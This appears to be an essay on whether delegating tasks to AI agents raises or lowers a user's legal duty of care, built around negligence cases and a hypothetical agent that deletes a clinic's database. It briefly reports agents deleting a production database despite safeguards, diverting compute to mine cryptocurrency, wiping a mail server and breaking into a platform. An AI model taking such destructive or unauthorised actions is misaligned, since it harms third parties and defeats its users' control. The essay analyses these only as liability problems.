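# Does Delegating a Task to a Capable AI Raise or Lower the User's Duty of Care?

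## What a duty of care is and what changes when an AI does the task

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain other people. For example, drivers owe one to other road users, and doctors owe one to their patients. People also have a matching moral obligation, whether or not a court would enforce it. Both obligations become harder to apply when a person hands a task to an AI agent, a system that chooses and takes its own actions to pursue a goal, such as running code, spending money or sending messages. The person gives up control over how the agent does the task, often after giving it only a vague goal, which names the desired result but leaves the means and limits open. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether delegating the task requires the person to take more care, less, or the same amount.

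Suppose a small firm runs appointment software for dental clinics and rents its storage from a cloud company. The office manager gives an agent the firm's login and types "cut our cloud bill". The agent lists what the firm pays for, finds a large database that nobody has used for two weeks, and deletes it. The database held the live records of a clinic that had closed for a two-week holiday, and the firm had no separate backup. When the clinic reopens, its appointments, contact details and unpaid invoices are gone. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), cites a real case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite safeguards.

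In the story, the firm is the user, the person or business that gives an agent a task. It is also the deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system into service in its own work or for its customers. The developer is the company that built the AI model or the agent product. These may be two companies, one that trained the model and one that wrapped it in software that can log in to cloud accounts. Official lists divide the roles differently. The lawyers whose discussions IMDA summarises counted seven, from model developers and toolmakers to end users and third parties. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The dental software firm fits that definition. A person who asks the same agent to tidy a shared family photo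 album does not, though they are still a user and can lose photos that belong to someone else.

With older tools, a human usually took the last step. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) discusses "decision-assistance" AI, which makes a recommendation that a doctor or financial adviser then acts on. A court could then ask whether the doctor had acted carefully. IMDA identifies three features of agents that bear on liability: they run with little or no human intervention between instruction and outcome, they break a goal into steps and choose among ways of reaching it, and they use tools to change things in the world. Nobody at the firm saw the words "delete database" before the deletion. The firm's chances to be careful therefore came almost entirely before the agent started, when it worded the instruction, gave the agent the powers that came with the login, went without a backup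 and decided to let the agent run unattended.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the branch of civil law that deals with carelessness, and the main way for people to get compensation when they have no contract with whoever harmed them. Its elements are much the same across common-law countries, including England, the United States and Singapore. The trial attorney Rick Wagner argues in Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) that the presence of an AI tool doesn't change those elements. Very few AI cases have reached the courts, as the lawyer Tom Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so arguments about AI rely for now on older cases about lamps, glass ampoules and barges.

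A claimant has to prove four things.

1. Duty. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. The classic English-language statement is Lord Atkin's "neighbour" test from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), under which people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure those closely affected by them.
2. Breach. The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, which is usually that of a reasonable person in the circumstances. That person is an imaginary figure of ordinary prudence. The office manager's sincere best effort is no defence if a reasonable firm would have done better, and a reasonable firm is not a perfect one.
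3. Causation. The harm would not have happened but for the breach. If a fire at the cloud company would have destroyed the same database that night, backup and all, the firm's failure to make a backup caused nothing.
4. Damage. The claimant suffered a loss of a sort that the law recognises, and the loss was not too remote from the breach. Had the clinic's records survived by luck, the firm would have been exactly as careless and would have owed nothing.

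### Foreseeability

Three of those elements (duty, breach and the remoteness of the damage) depend on foreseeability, and this is where AI agents cause most of the difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and that its user will not always foresee them. But the law does not require people to foresee the particular decision that did the damage. If it did, most claims against users would fail. The leading authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords that has also shaped English law.

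In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in, and the younger knocked a lamp into the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded, and he fell in and was badly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim for that reason. All five Law Lords disagreed, because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself. Lord Reid said that a known source of danger had "behaved in an unpredictable way", and that this was no defence. He added that a defendant is not liable if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable.

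The dental software firm is in much the same position as the workmen. It could have foreseen that an agent with the power to delete things, told to save money, might well delete something that somebody needed. Being unable to guess that a holiday closure would make a live database look abandoned would not excuse the firm.

Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to point to the particular chain of events. A court that asks only whether an agent might do some harm will find everything foreseeable, while one that asks whether an agent might mistake a holiday for disuse will find nothing foreseeable. Abungu wants American courts to accept broad categories when people sue developers, so that physical injury through an agent's malfunction, misalignment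 or misuse would count as foreseeable. That proposal covers only personal injury and rests on choices developers make when they build opaque systems, so applying it to users would need further argument. The House of Lords used an intermediate description, burns from a lamp. The equivalent for the firm is data loss through mistaken deletion. IMDA also mentions an agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and a user who had asked for a smaller cloud bill could more plausibly call that a different kind of harm.

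What a reasonable person foresees also depends on what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1954, spinal injections given for minor operations in 1947 had left two men paralysed from the waist down. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist knew how dangerous phenol would be in the spine and inspected every ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that a crack could be invisible. Competent anaesthetists generally did not know this until a warning appeared in a textbook in 1951. The court found no negligence. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," said Lord Justice Denning, who added that a hospital which kept up the practice after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

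The same conduct can thus be blameless one year and negligent a few years later. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* says that negligence claims against users of AI agents may become more relevant as the dangers become common knowledge. Whether a particular user was negligent then depends on whether a warning comparable to the 1951 textbook had been published by the time they acted.

Another part of the judgment is also relevant to AI agents. Somebody at the hospital must have jolted the ampoules, and Denning thought that person careless. But a nurse who jolted them could reasonably expect a later inspection to catch any crack, so in his view the paralysis lay outside the risk that the jolt created. A user can make a similar argument if they had good grounds to believe that an agent asks for approval before deleting anything. The argument is much weaker if the user never checked.

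### The Hand formula

Foreseeing a risk does not by itself oblige anyone to remove it, since almost everything people do carries some foreseeable risk. The best-known way of deciding which risks call for action comes from an American federal appeals court, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether leaving it unattended was careless. He found no general rule in the earlier cases and thought there could be none, because the owner's duty depended on three things that vary. They were the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

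B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Hand stressed that the risk changes with time and place, and is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. He also kept the burden in view. The barge, he wrote, must not be the attendant's prison. The court's actual ruling was narrow: the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless there was some excuse.

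Suppose an early agent wrongly deletes customer data once in every 500 jobs, at a cost to the customer of $200,000, and that a separate backup would remove nearly all the risk for $50 per job. The expected loss per job is $200,000 ÷ 500 = $400, far more than $50, so under the formula the firm is negligent if it leaves out the backup. The firm then switches to a better agent that makes the mistake once in 20,000 jobs. The expected loss drops to $10, and leaving out the backup is no longer negligent. Pleased with the results, the firm gives this agent access to every customer's data, so that a mistake would cost $5 million. The expected loss rises to $250, and leaving out the backup is negligent again.

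| Agent | P | L | P × L | Omitting a $50 precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 1 in 500 | $200,000 | $400 | Negligent |
| Better agent, same access | 1 in 20,000 | $200,000 | $10 | Not negligent |
| Better agent, wider access | 1 in 20,000 | $5 million | $250 | Negligent |

Greater capability can therefore change the result in either direction. Better agents make fewer mistakes, which lowers P, but people trust them with more, which raises L. In these figures, the improvement cut the probability of an accident by a factor of forty, yet a fivefold rise in the possible loss, to $1 million, would have brought the expected loss back up to $50. The formula does not show whether real users widen access that fast, which is an empirical question.

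The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the backup removes nearly all the risk, which many precautions don't. The burden should be compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. A $50 precaution that stopped only one early accident in ten would save $40 a job, and the firm could reasonably skip it. The second assumption is that the firm pays the $50 again for every job. If it could pay $50 once for a setting that protected it through a hundred jobs, the burden would be fifty cents a job, and the precaution would be warranted even for the better agent with its narrower access.

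B and P are also hard to estimate. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, considers a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see. Checking its output would require the doctors to see what human eyes can't, so B "approaches infinity" and nobody is negligent under the formula. That is a sound objection to treating human review as the universal precaution. It has less force against a backup, which works whether or not anybody understands why the agent did what it did. Nobody can estimate P well without records of past failures, and Htin proposes that deployers report their serious failures and near-misses to a central database.

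P has to be the probability that a reasonable person would have assigned to the accident beforehand. In *Roe*, a deep dye in the phenol would have revealed any leak, and arranging for it would have required only what Lord Justice Somervell called "the speaking of a sentence". That burden was almost nil compared with the loss, which was the use of two men's legs. The claim still failed, because in 1947 a competent anaesthetist had no reason to think that invisible cracks existed.

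### Five things that "raising the duty" can mean

A claim that delegating to an AI raises or lowers the user's duty may be an answer to any of these questions:

1. Does the user owe the injured person a duty at all?
2. How high is the standard of care?
3. Which precautions does that standard require?
4. How much blame does a lapse deserve?
5. Who pays?

It is easy to agree about one and suppose that the others are settled.

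Whether the dental software firm owes a duty of care is open to dispute. The clinic has a contract with the firm and can rely on its terms. The clinic's patients have no contract with the firm, so they would need to sue in negligence, where courts protect people's bodies and property more readily than their finances. Abungu does not address purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, urges courts to extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries that AI models cause by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A patient who loses only an appointment and a morning's pay may have no claim, however careless the firm was.

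The standard of care is different from the precautions it requires, though people often confuse them. In all three rows of the worked example, the standard is what a reasonable firm would do, and only the precautions change, because the risk changes. Someone who says that the firm with the wide-access agent "must be more careful" may mean only that it needs the backup. The claim that the standard itself should rise is much stronger, because it would mean holding an ordinary small business to the level of, say, a professional systems administrator. The law does sometimes set the standard by occupation. The court in *Roe* measured Dr Graham against competent anaesthetists, and Whittaker reports that English law expects lawyers, architects and doctors to bring their profession's ordinary skill to their use of AI.

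Blame comes in degrees, but a finding of breach is yes or no. One office manager might forget about backups, while another thinks of them, knows that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing, and takes the risk anyway. A court could find both negligent and order the same payment, though most people would blame the second more. Criminal law keeps some of this distinction, since criminal negligence in the UK requires a disregard for others' life and safety grave enough to amount to a crime. A finding of legal fault also does not settle the difficult question of moral blame for harm that nobody specifically foresaw.

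The party that pays for the harm need not be the one that was careless. The firm is liable for its office manager's carelessness under vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Whittaker explains that the firm cannot be vicariously liable for the agent, because an AI is not a legal person and so commits no wrong for which someone else could be liable. A contract or an insurance policy may then shift the cost to another party. Under strict liability, which does not depend on any lack of care, a developer might have to pay even though nobody was at fault. Selbst observes that the choice between such regimes may make little practical difference if the aim is only to prevent accidents, but matters a great deal if the aim is to have wrongdoers make good the harm they did. He objects to a system in which professionals could shed their duties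 "by buying a fancier computer". Making the developer pay would not settle whether the firm should have made a backup.

### Harm to others and harm to the user

The agent might just as easily have deleted the firm's own payroll files. Nobody owes themselves a duty of care in negligence, so a business may take risks with its own data. Its carelessness matters legally when it tries to recover the loss from someone else. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) is a law firm's account of a statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body. It notes that courts may reduce damages where claimants contributed to their own loss. Colorado law goes further and bars recovery once the claimant's share of the fault equals or exceeds the defendants'. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives the example of personal agents that allegedly committed their users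 to large sponsorship payments. If such a user had knowingly waived the product's safeguards, the waiver might weaken their claim against the developer.

*Carroll Towing* was itself a case of this sort, although people usually cite it for duties to others. The *Anna C*'s owner was trying to recover the cost of its own barge. A tug's crew had mishandled the mooring lines, which led to a collision. The barge's absent attendant could not have stopped them, so the Second Circuit let the owner recover in full for the collision damage. But an attendant on board would have noticed the leak and called for help, and nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

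One deletion can do both kinds of harm. The clinic loses its records, and the firm loses the clinic's business and perhaps its own reputation. The $200,000 in the worked example covers only the clinic's loss. The firm may give its own losses as little weight as it likes, but not the clinic's.

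## The view that delegation demands more care from the user

The office manager who typed "cut our cloud bill" gave up the chance to check each database before the agent deleted it. On one view, the manager therefore owed the clinic more thought before starting the agent than someone deleting old files by hand would need at any one step. The retired American judge Brian MacKenzie comes close to this view in *AI Tort Liability* (2025), where he writes that AI relieves nobody of legal responsibility and, if anything, "heightens the duty to anticipate" what a partly independent system may do.

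In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The user chooses to start a process that they will not steer.
2. They know, or should know, that such processes sometimes do serious harm.
3. The agent's speed and access enlarge the loss that one mistake can cause.
4. The moment of instruction is the user's best chance to set limits.
5. So the user owes more foresight at that moment than they would owe if they did the task themselves.

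MacKenzie also thinks that the negligence principles American courts have used for over a century can handle AI without change. By a heightened duty, he therefore means that users must take more precautions under the existing standard of care. The American rules on delegated work give almost no support to a stricter standard.

Most of those rules are in the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatements do not bind courts, but courts often adopt their sections word for word. The relevant sections, none of which mentions AI, deal with people who use bad instruments, hand dangerous things to the wrong person, give careless orders or hire others for risky work.

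### Starting a process that someone else steers

Under section 409 of the Second Restatement, someone who hires an independent contractor (a person who does a job by their own methods) is generally not liable for physical harm the contractor causes. The rule has many exceptions, and Justice Roberts (1979) began in *Gonzalez v. United States Steel Corp* by quoting a leading scholar's remark that cases involving fewer than two of them are "comparatively rare".

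Section 409 is tolerable for injured people because they can usually sue the contractor instead. If the dental software firm had hired a freelance administrator who carelessly deleted the records, the freelancer would have owed a duty of care too, but an AI agent owes no duties to anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that AI agents lack the duties of loyalty and care that human agents owe to the people they act for, and concludes that the law must assign the duty elsewhere, possibly to the deployer. The same reasoning applies to duties owed to strangers. When a user delegates to an AI, the injured person has no contractor to sue, so the main reason for protecting the hirer is missing.

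Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reached a similar conclusion. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson, at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, criticised describing agents in human terms to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

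The remark supports the claim that users stay responsible. It doesn't show that they must be more careful, since some tools, such as chainsaws, require more care than others, such as brooms. Ferguson was also talking about companies and the consumer protection law that the FTC enforces, which is different from a clinic's negligence claim. It is also unclear who counts as the person giving the order. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it is uncertain whether the business using a model or the company that built it would be blamed, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants "the creators" to be liable.

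### What the user knows about the agent

The second premise has better support in legal doctrine. Section 307 of the Second Restatement makes it negligent to use an instrument that the user knows, or should know, to be so incompetent, inappropriate or defective that its use creates an unreasonable risk to others. The instrument can be a human being, an animal or a thing, so a court could apply the section to an AI agent without deciding which of the three it most resembles.

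The clinic would have difficulty arguing that the agent was "incompetent", because an agent that wrongly deletes data once in 20,000 jobs may well have a better record than the person it replaced. "Inappropriate" is a stronger argument, because an agent that is excellent at finding waste can still be the wrong tool for a storage account in which nothing distinguishes live databases from unused ones.

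Section 390, on negligent entrustment, covers people who supply a chattel (a movable object) to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or a similar cause. The Kansas Supreme Court recognised an earlier version of the rule in *Priestly v. Skourup* (1935). In *Barsness v. General Diesel* (North Dakota, 1986), a seriously injured man relied on section 390 in his claim against a company that had supplied a crane to an inexperienced operator.

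The dental software firm's cloud login is comparable to the crane. The analogy is imperfect, because a login is not an ordinary chattel and an agent is not a person, but it is useful for examining the powers the firm could choose to hand over rather than the agent's reasoning, which it couldn't choose. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on a rule that fits better. The Restatement of Agency makes a principal (the person an agent acts for) liable for harm that results from negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would cover both giving the agent the login and letting it run unattended.

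Section 390 uses the standard "reason to know", which covers what a sensible person would infer from information they already have. Section 307 uses "should know", which also covers what they would have learned by making the inquiries that reasonable care requires. A manager who has never read about agents going wrong therefore has a better defence under section 390 than under section 307.

Users at the other extreme know more than most. Under Section 12 of the Third Restatement, a court takes unusual skill or knowledge into account when it judges whether someone was reasonably careful. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. A manager who had read that account, or had watched the firm's own agent delete the wrong folder a month earlier, would have to act on that knowledge.

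Most users fall between the two, and the question for them is what everyone should know by now. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook writes that an agent told to "send an email" will foreseeably open the application, write the text and send it, so a user might be responsible if the email is defamatory. Responsibility is harder to assign for steps the agent chooses for itself. Krook imagines a user who types "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that the agent has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people online to help run it. The user has committed no crime, because they lacked intent, and Krook thinks negligence would also be hard to show.

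He expects that to change as the dangers become widely known. If industries also settle on standards for using agents, a business that falls far below them may count as reckless. Krook would go further and impose strict liability on users for risks that are common knowledge.

Zweifel-Keegan's prediction about negligence is plausible, but the known risk has to resemble the one the user faces. He treats the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents as the moment when the cybersecurity risks of AI stopped being theoretical. Those agents were built to hack, and the company running them confined them poorly. A small firm can learn rather little from that incident about whether a cost-cutting agent will mistake a system left idle over a holiday for one that is no longer needed, and the deleted mail server is a much closer comparison.

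### Speed, access and dangerous work

The third premise is that an agent's mistake can cause a larger loss, L in the Hand formula, than a person's. An agent with the firm's login could delete every customer's database before anyone complained, while a person with the same login might delete only one.

Section 413 is the Restatement's main rule for people who hand over dangerous work. It applies when the hirer should recognise that the work is likely to create "a peculiar unreasonable risk of physical harm to others" unless someone takes special precautions. The hirer must either require those precautions in the contract or take reasonable care to provide for them in some other way. According to the section's comments, a "peculiar" risk need not be abnormally great. It must arise from the work itself, and the rule does not cover the ordinary risks of routine activities such as driving.

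*Gonzalez* shows the kind of work the rule covers. U.S. Steel had hired a contractor, Gray, to tear worn bricks out of a blast furnace's stoves, which were each about 110 feet high. Workers sent the debris down an eighty-foot wooden chute, which clogged and collapsed, killing one man and injuring another. Roberts likened the job to demolishing a building. In *Woolen v. Aerojet* (1962), the Supreme Court of California applied an earlier version of section 413 to an explosion in a tank that a contractor's workers were painting. An adequate fan would have prevented the explosion. Two of the painters testified that they had not known the coating could explode, which is a good reason to make the hirer consider the danger too.

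By this test, an agent that searches a storage account with a read-only login is doing routine work, but the job resembles demolition if the agent can delete live records whose owners would not notice the loss for two weeks.

An AI agent differs from a human contractor in that the user cannot make a contract with it to take precautions. Gray had signed a contract making it solely responsible for its workers' safety, and Roberts held that this would satisfy U.S. Steel's duty under section 413 if the two companies had anticipated a chute when they signed. When a user tells an agent to "delete nothing without asking", nobody has promised to honour the instruction, and nobody will pay if the agent ignores it. Unless the developer accepts the responsibility by contract, the user has to provide the precaution in some other way, perhaps with a backup or a login with fewer permissions. In this respect,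 delegating to an AI demands more of the user than delegating to a competent firm of people.

Sections 416 and 427 also concern dangerous work, but they don't support a heavier duty of care. *Henderson Brothers Stores, Inc. v. Smiley*, a California appeal of 1981, describes section 413 as direct liability for the hirer's own failure to provide for precautions. Sections 416 and 427 instead impose vicarious liability. They create non-delegable duties, which make the hirer liable for the contractor's negligence "irrespective of whether the employer himself has been at fault", in the words that Roberts quotes from the Restatement. Because they apply even to a hirer who was not at fault, liability under them doesn't imply that the hirer should have been more careful. Both sections also presuppose a negligent contractor, and an AI agent cannot be negligent in law.

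### Section 410 and the instruction to cut the cloud bill

The fourth premise concerns the instruction itself. If a contractor causes physical harm while following "orders or directions negligently given by the employer", section 410 makes the hirer liable as though the hirer had done the act personally.

The closest precedent for delegating a vague goal is *Lee Posner v. Paul's Trucking Service, Inc* (Judge Coffin, 1967). A Chicago transport broker had hired an independent driver, Hoefle, to take a load of frozen eggs 1,050 miles to Fall River, Massachusetts, by the following afternoon. Hoefle drove alone, fell asleep on a foggy turnpike and hit a parked car, seriously injuring a passenger in it. Hoefle said the broker had given him an arrival time but had not told him to drive without rest.

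Coffin calculated that, to meet the deadline, Hoefle would have to average 65 miles an hour for sixteen hours if he slept or rested for the other eight. With five hours' sleep, he would still need to average 55. A jury could therefore find that the deadline itself created an unreasonable risk. Coffin compared the deadline to the Restatement's example of a taxi passenger who offers the driver $5 to reach the station in five minutes regardless of traffic signals. He also stressed that the claim rested on the broker's own negligence in giving the order, not on liability for Hoefle's.

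Section 410 requires a contractor, and the dental software firm didn't hire one. That should not matter much to the clinic, because section 410 is an exception to the protection section 409 usually gives hirers, and a firm that used software has no obvious claim to that protection. The firm's careless instruction would itself be ordinary negligence.

There must also be an order or direction. "Cut our cloud bill" can qualify even though, like the broker's deadline, it names a result but no method. It does not matter that the agent could have cut the bill another way or stopped to ask. Coffin ordered a new trial because the trial judge had led the jury to think the instruction had to be binding on Hoefle. Coffin thought it was enough that the instruction was dangerous and that Hoefle was likely to follow it.

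The hardest step is deciding whether the firm gave the order negligently. Under the drafters' comment on section 410, an order is negligent if the hirer knows, or should know, that the work involves an unreasonable risk of physical harm. A bare instruction to cut a cloud bill is much less dangerous than the egg deadline, which could hardly be met safely, because the bill can be cut without such risk, for instance by cancelling idle servers or negotiating a discount.

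A target could change that. Suppose the firm pays $10,000 a month, of which $5,500 is for customers' databases, and the manager tells the agent to cut the bill by 60% before midnight. Cancelling everything except the databases saves only $4,500 of the required $6,000, so the other $1,500 must come from the databases. This instruction implies danger, as the deadline did, and the manager could have found that out with simple arithmetic.

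Without such a target, the result depends on how much the firm should have foreseen about the agent's likely methods. The judges in *Gonzalez* disagreed about a similar question. U.S. Steel had ordered Gray to remove more bricks after he had started on another part of the stove. Roberts held that a jury could find the order negligent, because U.S. Steel should have known that it would force Gray out of the normal sequence and require a chute, and a metal chute had already clogged on the same job. Justice Nix dissented on the grounds that the wooden chute was Gray's idea, U.S. Steel had given no directions about it, and nobody had warned U.S. Steel that the work had become more dangerous. The dental software firm would probably escape liability under section 410 on Nix's reasoning, but the clinic could use Roberts's to argue that anyone who gives an agent that instruction and that login should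 expect deletions.

The law review article *Liability of an Employer* describes a ruling that would further help the clinic. A landowner hired blasters who habitually broke an ordinance by leaving the rock uncovered. The court treated his implied permission to continue as equivalent to an order. The article accepts the result but calls the reasoning "highly fictitious", which is fair because knowing what someone will do is different from telling them to do it. Either way, if cost-cutting agents become known for deleting idle databases, a user who sets no limit will find it hard to describe the deletion as the agent's own idea.

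The agent must also have acted in pursuit of the order. It plainly did so when it deleted files to save money, but would not have if it had mined cryptocurrency. The harm must also be physical, meaning injury to a person or damage to land or tangible things. Deleted appointments and invoices may not qualify, and the clinic might do better to sue on its contract. If the manager had typed "cut our electricity bill" and the agent had switched off a freezer full of a neighbour's vaccines, the spoiled vaccines would count as physical harm.

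The same comment on section 410 deals with dangers discovered during the work. If a contractor discovers a danger and carries on without telling the hirer, only the contractor is negligent, but a hirer who is told and insists on the original order becomes liable. A manager who clicks "continue" after the agent warns that a database may still be in use is in the same position as the hirer who insists. If no warning appears, the comment would place the fault on the contractor, but here there is no contractor. The clinic would then need to show that the firm was careless earlier or make a claim against the developer.

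### More care, or the same care earlier

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion depends on whether "more" means more care at the start or more in total. A user who delegates needs more foresight at the start than someone working by hand, but may take less care in total because they then do something else.

Careful wording also gives the user only partial control over an agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that even detailed instructions leave an agent some room for interpretation, so it may still act in ways its user did not expect. Restricting the agent's login so that it cannot delete anything is more dependable than telling it what not to delete, and the user can usually do both at the same time. The case for extra care at that point is therefore better understood as covering the whole set-up, not only the instructions.

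Some products let the user review an agent's plan. *Acting with AI* treats an informed switch to autonomous mode as another waiver of safeguards, which may increase the user's share of the fault. In other products, a single instruction may launch a team of sub-agents that act without further confirmation, so the user has no later opportunity for review. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when a developer's design prevents the user from observing those sub-agents, the user's failure to step in cannot break the chain of causation from the developer's fault. The lack of later review makes the initial set-up more important, but it also limits what anyone can fairly demand of the user afterwards.

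### Objections and replies

An obvious objection to Ferguson's comparison is that an AI agent, unlike a hammer, can choose its own actions. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) develops this objection. Courts can usually allocate responsibility when either the user closely controls the output or the developer can foresee the uses and harms. For example, someone who drafts a contract by prompting ChatGPT repeatedly will probably be responsible for errors in it. Agents weaken the link between any human decision and a particular act, and they make it harder to determine what anyone could have foreseen.

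But the case for more care doesn't depend on the agent being a tool. Hoefle was an adult who chose to keep driving, and the broker could still be negligent for the deadline it gave him. Section 307 applies to people and animals as well as things. If the kind of harm is foreseeable, an agent's freedom to choose its methods is a reason to think harder about which methods it might choose. Mistaken deletion is clearly foreseeable. The pyramid scheme is more doubtful, and the complaint is still largely persuasive there.

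Others worry that the second premise is too broad. Everyone now knows that agents sometimes do harm, so if that knowledge were enough to make a user negligent, every use of an agent would be negligent. Nix had a similar fear about contractors, and repeated an older warning against extending liability until anyone with important work to do "would hesitate about entrusting it to anybody".

The reply relies on the Hand formula, which requires a precaution only when its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents. Users who know in general that agents make mistakes should take easy precautions, such as withholding powers the task does not need. A firm with only that general knowledge can reasonably rely on a backup, but a firm that knows its agent treats two weeks without activity as abandonment should check for holidays. This reply is a partial concession, because the many users who take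 easy precautions bear no heavier burden than before.

The third worry is that if informed users owe more, a firm might prefer to learn as little as possible. The usual answer comes from *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837 reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*. The defendant's haystack caught fire spontaneously, and the fire spread to his neighbour's property. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgment, but the court refused to adopt a standard "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". In the same way, a court would judge the dental software firm by what a prudent firm would have found out before giving an agent its customers' data.

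This answer works when the relevant knowledge is common, but less well when a user knows more than most. Open Casebook's *Negligence* asks students how far expectations should rise for people with extra abilities, and section 12 of the Third Restatement does raise them. Suppose one firm pays a specialist to test its agent and learns about the two-week habit, while a rival pays nobody. The first firm must act on what it learned, while the rival need only do what an ordinary firm would do and has saved the specialist's fee. The rival will probably have more accidents, and a court might decide that a business with so much customer data should have tested its agent too. If it doesn't, the rival gains a legal advantage from its ignorance, at least until the habit becomes common knowledge.

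## The view that delegation demands less care from the user

The rival firm, which paid nobody to test its agent, could offer a better defence than ignorance by arguing that it chose an agent with a good record, that the agent managed cloud storage better than anyone on its staff, and that a sensible business leaves such work to whoever does it best. People take the same attitude to surgeons and electricians, and they don't call a patient careless for not supervising the operation.

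A general version of this defence runs:

1. People may rely on those who are more competent than they are.
2. Someone who chooses a helper carefully has already done much of what the duty of care requires.
3. An agent often reaches its goal by means that its user could not have foreseen.
4. Checking every step defeats the purpose of delegating, and can make the result worse where the agent is the better judge.
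5. So the user owes less care over how the task is done than they would owe if they did it themselves.

The conclusion covers only how the task is done, so the user remains responsible for deciding to delegate and for choosing the agent. The third premise adds less support than it seems to, because under *Hughes v Lord Advocate* a user has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how the agent would cause it. The fourth depends partly on whether human checking improves results, which is an empirical question. The first two premises have the most legal support, nearly all of it from cases about people who hired other people.

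### Lifts and icy steps

In England, as in America, someone who hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence, apart from exceptions such as dangerous work. In *Rowe v Herman and others*, for example, reported in Estates Gazette, the owners of a London property hired a company that laid metal plates across the pavement outside. The company left the plates behind when it finished the job, and a neighbour tripped over them. The Court of Appeal found for the owners.

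The rule is harder to apply when the accident happens on the hirer's own premises, because occupiers owe their visitors a duty of care whoever does the repairs. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), the landlord of a block of flats had kept control of its hydraulic lift. According to LawTeacher's *Haseldine v C.A. Daw* (2021), an engineering company maintained the lift every month, and the landlord's insurer inspected it from time to time. The engineers had told the landlord that the rams, the pistons that raise the lift, were badly worn. The lift fell and injured a passenger after the engineers worked on it negligently during a visit. The Court of Appeal held that the engineers were liable and the landlord was not, because the landlord lacked the engineering knowledge to judge whether the lift was safe and had hired people who had it.

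*A Quick Summary of Haseldine v Daw* also concludes that reasonable occupiers hire professionals to inspect what they cannot check themselves, such as lifts and wiring. On that reading, relying on an expert is part of the duty of care, and a landlord who worked on the lift himself would have been careless. If agents became clearly better than a firm's staff at some technical task, the firm could one day be considered careless for insisting on doing it by hand.

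English law might easily have settled on a harsher rule. Bailey (2012), in *Occupiers' Liability*, quotes the Victorian jurist Frederick Pollock, who thought that an occupier could not escape liability by hiring a contractor, "however careful he may be in the choice of that contractor". The House of Lords took a similar view in *Thomson v Cremin*, decided before *Haseldine* but not published in the law reports until 1953. At the time, the Lords could not depart from their own decisions, so only Parliament could change the rule. In 1954 the Law Reform Committee recommended reversing *Thomson*, and legislation followed in 1957.

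Section 2(4)(b) of the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1957* applies when a contractor's faulty construction, maintenance or repair work injures a visitor. The occupier is not normally answerable if:

1. it was reasonable to give the work to a contractor;
2. the occupier took any steps they reasonably should have taken to make sure that the contractor was competent; and
3. the occupier took any steps they reasonably should have taken to make sure that the work had been properly done.

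The third condition is consistent with the result in *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945). A cleaner had brushed the snow off a step but put nothing down on the ice that remained, and a twelve-year-old pupil slipped and hurt himself. The Court of Appeal held the school's authorities liable. Anyone can see whether a step is icy, so the authorities had no good reason to leave that judgment to the cleaner.

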